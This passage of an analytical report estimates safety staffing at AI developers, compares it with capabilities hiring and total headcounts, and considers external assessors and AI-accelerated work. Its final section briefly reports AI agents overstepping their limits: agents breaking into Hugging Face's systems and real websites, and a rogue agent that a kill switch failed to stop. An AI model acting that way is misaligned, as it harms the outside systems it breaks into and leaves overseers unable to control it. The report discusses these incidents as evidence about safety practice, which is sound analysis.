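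Differences in how the estimates define safety staff probably make them vary by a factor of two or three. On the 80,000 Hours job board, 37% of the developers' advertisements listed research as a skill. If the same share of safety staff are researchers, a count of all safety staff would be about 2.7 times a count of researchers alone. Glass.ai's broad count at Anthropic was three times McAleese's narrow one, or about twice after allowing for the company's growth in the six months between the two counts.

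| Starting figure | After growing with the company to March 2026 | Under a broader definition | Error needed to reach 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 15 | 22 | 44 to 66 | a factor of 3 to 4.5 |
| Kokotajlo, 16 | 52 | 104 to 156 | a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 |

Kokotajlo's figure is therefore fairly easy to reconcile with 200, especially as it leaves out anyone OpenAI hired after the others had left. McAleese's figure can be reconciled with 200 only if he missed most of the people he was trying to count. He may have done so, because he estimated staff numbers partly from published work, and OpenAI's researchers may not have published all their work.

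The figure of 200 may also be too high. If 200 of the 254 people that Glass.ai found outside Anthropic were at OpenAI, only about 50 were at Google DeepMind. But Google DeepMind's AGI safety team alone had 30 to 50 people in August 2024 and was growing by nearly half every year, and Glass.ai was also looking for security staff and others outside that team. So 200 is probably more than Glass.ai found at OpenAI, though the true number could still be that high, since Glass.ai missed people everywhere. The figures are compatible with a few dozen people working on the safety of future systems in early 2026, and 100 to 200 working on safety in a broad sense.

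### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

| Company | Date | Safety staff | Who counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | 8% of staff, or 24 to 76 people | "Security-adjacent" staff | Company disclosure |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 40 FTE | Full-time technical safety research | McAleese's estimate |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | 119 | Alignment, security and protection of users | Glass.ai's search |
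| Google DeepMind | 2022 | 10 | Technical safety researchers | McAleese's estimate, after he doubled it |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30 to 50 | AGI Safety & Alignment team | A team member's reply to a reader |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 30 FTE, plus 10 on governance | Full-time technical safety research | McAleese's estimate |

The range for Anthropic in May 2024 is wide because its total headcount at the time is uncertain. It had about 300 employees in late 2023 and about 950 in November 2024.

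An insider at Google DeepMind and an outsider, McAleese, both estimated a few dozen people. McAleese's estimate still looks low. If the team had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have had between 45 and 76 people by September 2025, one and a half to two and a half times that estimate. Glass.ai's count is broader, so neither estimate can confirm it, and no other broad count exists for the company.

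The estimated share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety needs correcting because it relied on an outdated total headcount. Glass.ai's count of 119 people was about 6% of the roughly 2,000 employees that Olson reported in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the registration statement Anthropic filed in October for its share offering lists 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, about 170% more than a year before. That implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025. The 2,000 figure is therefore implausible for February, since it would mean that a company growing this fast had added almost no one in four months.

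If Anthropic grew steadily over the year, it would have had about 3,100 employees in mid-March, when Olson published Glass.ai's count. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, updated in May, gave around 3,000, which would imply about 2,700 in March. Either March total puts Anthropic's safety share at about 4% and lowers the share across all four companies from 3.4% to just over 3%.

### Whether the methods rank the companies alike

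The estimates don't agree on whether Anthropic or OpenAI has more safety staff. McAleese ranks Anthropic first with 40 people, followed by Google DeepMind with 30 and OpenAI with 15, but Mentat's figure of 200 for OpenAI is well above Glass.ai's 119 for Anthropic. Comparing shares of total staff doesn't settle the order either, because OpenAI's 200 out of 4,500 is 4.4%, slightly more than Anthropic's corrected share and clearly less than its uncorrected 6%. The ranking depends on which source an analyst trusts and how recent a headcount they found.

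Reputation is more consistent. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* suggests that people in AI safety generally ranked Anthropic first, followed by Google DeepMind, then OpenAI and Thinking Machines (a newer American company) as equals, then Mistral, Meta and xAI, and finally three Chinese developers. The three scorecards also put Anthropic first, but the lower places differ. In the Future of Life Institute's July index, Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of xAI and Mistral. Anyone who labels job titles or papers already knows these reputations, and may give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

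Every source that covers xAI's staffing puts it at or near the bottom, but its scorecard position has not always been as low. Axios reported that the company dropped from fourth to seventh in the latest index. xAI probably did not have a large safety staff when it ranked fourth, since insiders put its team at two or three people for most of 2025. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the same edition, but this does not necessarily mean it hired more safety staff.

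The methods agree that xAI has far fewer safety staff than the three largest developers, but they don't show which of those three has the most.

### Total headcounts since 2023

To tell whether safety staffing is keeping up, an analyst needs to know how fast the companies themselves have grown.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | no figure |
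| September 2025 | about 1,960 (implied by the filing) | no figure |
| March 2026 | 2,700 to 3,100 (interpolated) | about 4,500 |
| July 2026 | no figure | about 4,500 |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | no figure |
| End of 2026 | no figure | 8,000 (reported plan) |

Anthropic's headcount has roughly tripled every year since the start of 2023, but hiring has been uneven. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed down. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said. The filing's figure of 940 for the end of 2024 fits his account.

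Other published totals are less reliable. Contrary Research also reports that Anthropic had 1,097 employees as of 2025, up 471% since 2022. That implies about 190 employees in 2022, more than twice the 85 that The Information reported for the start of 2023. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* cites a November 2026 Fortune estimate of "more than 2,500" employees. That is consistent with a total of 5,300, but using 2,500 as the denominator would roughly double the safety share.

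OpenAI's planned headcount of 8,000 comes from two anonymous sources who spoke to the Financial Times. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Most of the new employees would work in product development, engineering, research and sales.

### What it takes to keep a share constant

Suppose that 200 of OpenAI's 4,500 employees work on safety, or 4.4%. To have the same share at 8,000, the company would need

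200 × 8,000 / 4,500 ≈ 356

safety staff, an increase of 156. If 15% of the original 200 left in the meantime, it would have to find 186 new people.

OpenAI's safety staff must grow by 78% to keep their share of the workforce, whether they now number 15 or 200, so an outsider can state the required growth without knowing the starting number. A team of 15 would have to reach 27. If a team of 200 grew at 47% a year, as Google DeepMind's team did in 2023 and 2024, it would have about 267 people after nine months, or 3.3% of staff.

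OpenAI's advertised jobs suggest that reaching 356 would be difficult. Research made up 7% of its open roles in March, according to Denain and Hutcheson. If 7% of the 3,500 new employees were researchers, nearly two-thirds of those 245 people would have to work on safety to supply the 156 needed, unless many of the new safety staff were engineers or came from other departments.

Anthropic has already been through similar growth. Its workforce grew by between 70% and 95% from March to September 2026, so Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff would have had to rise to between about 200 and 235 to remain the same share of the workforce. The 150 product engineers Anthropic reassigned in August could have made up the difference. Assuming it hired no other safety staff, the share rose from 4% in March to about 5% in September if all of these engineers count as safety staff, and fell to 2.2% if none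 do. Whether Anthropic kept pace over those six months may therefore depend mainly on how an analyst classifies them.

### Three different claims about growth

People who say safety is falling behind may mean that companies are cutting safety staff, that safety staff are a shrinking share of the workforce, or that their number is growing more slowly than the number of people making models more capable. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

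The number of safety staff has probably grown at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew quickly in 2023 and 2024, and much of the company's risk assessment has since spread to other teams. The evidence for Anthropic is indirect. The company advertised 253 safety and security posts in three years and now has more than five times as many employees as at the end of 2024, so some of that growth probably went to safety. OpenAI told Olson that its safety teams were growing too but gave no figures, and the group that Kokotajlo followed had shrunk by nearly half in 2024. The number of OpenAI staff working on safety in a broad sense has probably risen since 2023, but the number preparing for AGI may have risen or fallen.

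Safety staff have also probably become a smaller share of OpenAI's workforce, at least under Kokotajlo's narrow definition. His group of 30 was between 3% and 4% of the company if OpenAI had between 770 and 1,000 employees in early 2024. To keep that share, OpenAI would have needed between 135 and 175 such staff by March 2026. Nobody has reported close to that many people working on AGI safety there. Even the reported 200 would be enough only if most of them did this kind of work. The evidence for a falling share is weaker for Anthropic, because its two staff counts use different definitions, and weaker still for Google DeepMind, which has no comparable series of total headcounts.

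The comparison with capabilities researchers is the most important and has the least evidence behind it. A short identity helps to show why a falling share of the workforce can't settle it:

safety / all staff = (safety / capabilities) × (capabilities / all staff)

A fall in either ratio on the right can lower the share on the left. To see how far the two measures of safety staffing can come apart, suppose 900 of OpenAI's 4,500 employees are capabilities researchers and the company adds another 245 as it grows to 8,000. The number of safety staff it adds could then have these effects:

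| Safety staff added to the original 200 | Safety share of all staff | Safety to capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion | 4.4% | 1 to 4.5 |
| None | 2.5% | 1 to 5.7 |
| 54 | 3.2% | 1 to 4.5 |
| 100 | 3.75% | 1 to 3.8 |
| 156 | 4.4% | 1 to 3.2 |

Adding 100 safety staff would reduce their share of the workforce but also reduce the number of capabilities researchers per safety staff member. The figure of 900 is invented, and the 245 may be too low because many engineers who help train models don't have "research" in their job titles. With 1,000 additional capabilities staff, OpenAI would need 422 safety staff to keep one for every 4.5 capabilities staff, which is more than it would need to keep their share of the workforce constant.

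Commentary on staffing often fails to distinguish between comparing safety staff with capabilities staff and comparing them with all employees. Olson wrote that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error next to the money going into making systems more powerful, but Glass.ai's 3.4% is a share of all the companies' employees, including lawyers and sales staff. Mentat describes OpenAI's expansion as "capability hiring accelerating", although the reported plan also covers product and sales jobs. Both may still be right about the imbalance. Capabilities researchers could heavily outnumber safety staff, and the ratio of safety to capabilities staff could be far too low even if it isn't getting worse.

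OpenAI's merger of safety and research under one vice-president, which Stan reported in July, has made the ratio harder to estimate. Outsiders can no longer tell the two kinds of researcher apart by department, and will have to sort them by the projects they work on.

### Labour that a headcount misses

AI systems now do some of the work on both sides of the ratio. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If the number of engineers grew in line with the workforce, the company was producing about 250 times as much code as it had less than two years earlier.

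The company isn't making 250 times as much progress. AI-written code can be longer than necessary, and engineers may use it for small tools that nobody would have bothered to build before. Some of the code belongs to safety projects. Anthropic has an interest in impressing investors, although it could face lawsuits if the figures in its filing were false. But even a small fraction of that increase would mean that 100 capabilities engineers in 2026 get more done than 100 did in 2024.

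Suppose a developer has 100 assurance staff and 500 capabilities staff, and AI makes part of each job ten times faster. Assurance staff spend 60% of their time running tests, which AI speeds up, and 40% interpreting the results and questioning the people who built the model, which it doesn't. A ten-day assurance job now takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 days, so each person does about 2.2 times as much. If AI can speed up 90% of capabilities work, a ten-day capabilities job takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 days, and each person does about 5.3 times as much.

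| | Assurance | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 500 | 1 to 5 |
| Equivalent people without AI | 217 | 2,632 | 1 to 12 |

The headcount ratio is unchanged, but capabilities work is now far ahead. Most of the difference comes from the slower part of each job. Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes how speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up most of the time.

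The percentages are assumptions, and they could favour assurance. Red-teaming has a clear measure of success, since an attack either gets through or doesn't, and Anthropic's automated system matched or beat human attackers in every comparison the company made. If most assurance work were like that, a small team could keep up with a much larger one. But someone reviewing a safety case has to notice what nobody thought to test, and a developer that uses its own model as the reviewer may find that the model shares its blind spots. So AI is likely to speed up testing much more than independent review, and a developer could run many more tests while the people who decide whether those tests are adequate fall behind.

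Companies also intend to automate more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Under that plan, the number of human capabilities researchers would become a less and less reliable guide to how fast capabilities advance. A headcount ratio could even improve as a developer automated its capabilities researchers' jobs and kept its human reviewers.

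A count of employees also misses outsiders who do assurance work on site. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will independently evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's protocols cover an on-site environment for the assessors, conflicts of interest and the publication of results. McAleese's 2025 table gives these four organisations 94 FTE between them. If each sent three people to work full-time at OpenAI, the 12 assessors would nearly equal McAleese's estimate of the total number of technical safety researchers OpenAI itself employed. They would also be more independent than employees.

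### Staffing and incidents

The events of 2026 don't support the expectation that a larger safety staff means fewer accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic found that its models had broken into real websites in three incidents during an evaluation. Both companies have large safety teams by industry standards, and Anthropic came first on all three scorecards.

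These incidents don't show that safety staff are useless, either. Companies with highly capable agents have more ways to cause this kind of accident than companies whose models can't break into anything. They may also test their agents harder, and Anthropic's breaches happened during tests. Anthropic noticed its incidents only when it reviewed its records, so a developer with nobody to do that could have had the same accidents and reported none.

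David Robinson, who left OpenAI after more than three years, blames its culture. He was its safety transparency lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company fixes problems only after they appear, citing the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he thinks developers should learn from nuclear power and aviation by planning slowly and building in "layers of redundancy". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

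Robinson's proposal would take more people, because redundancy means having a second person check what the first has checked. How much the second person adds depends on how independent they are of the first. If two reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared assumption, such as a belief that the test environment has no internet access, just over 5% get past both. A developer that doubled its reviewers without changing that assumption would therefore reduce missed faults about twentyfold, rather than a hundredfold, compared with having no reviewers.

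Robinson is one former employee, and his essay can't show how much the culture contributed to either incident. But it offers a plausible reason why two companies with the same number of safety staff could have very different records.

There are too few companies to test any of this statistically. Four developers can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a ranking by safety staff would have a 1 in 12 chance of matching a ranking by incidents perfectly, in one direction or the other, by luck alone. An ordinary correlation across four companies would have to be stronger than 0.95 to pass the usual test of significance. The data are also not good enough to attempt one, because recent estimates of OpenAI's safety staff differ by a factor of 13, and with only a handful of known breaches, a single new disclosure could reorder the companies.

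Incidents may also lead companies to add safety staff. xAI tried to recruit safety staff after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, and Anthropic moved its 150 engineers in August, weeks after it found the breaches in its records. If so, the companies with the most recent accidents would have the most safety staff in a count taken that autumn, even if every one of those people was making another accident less likely.
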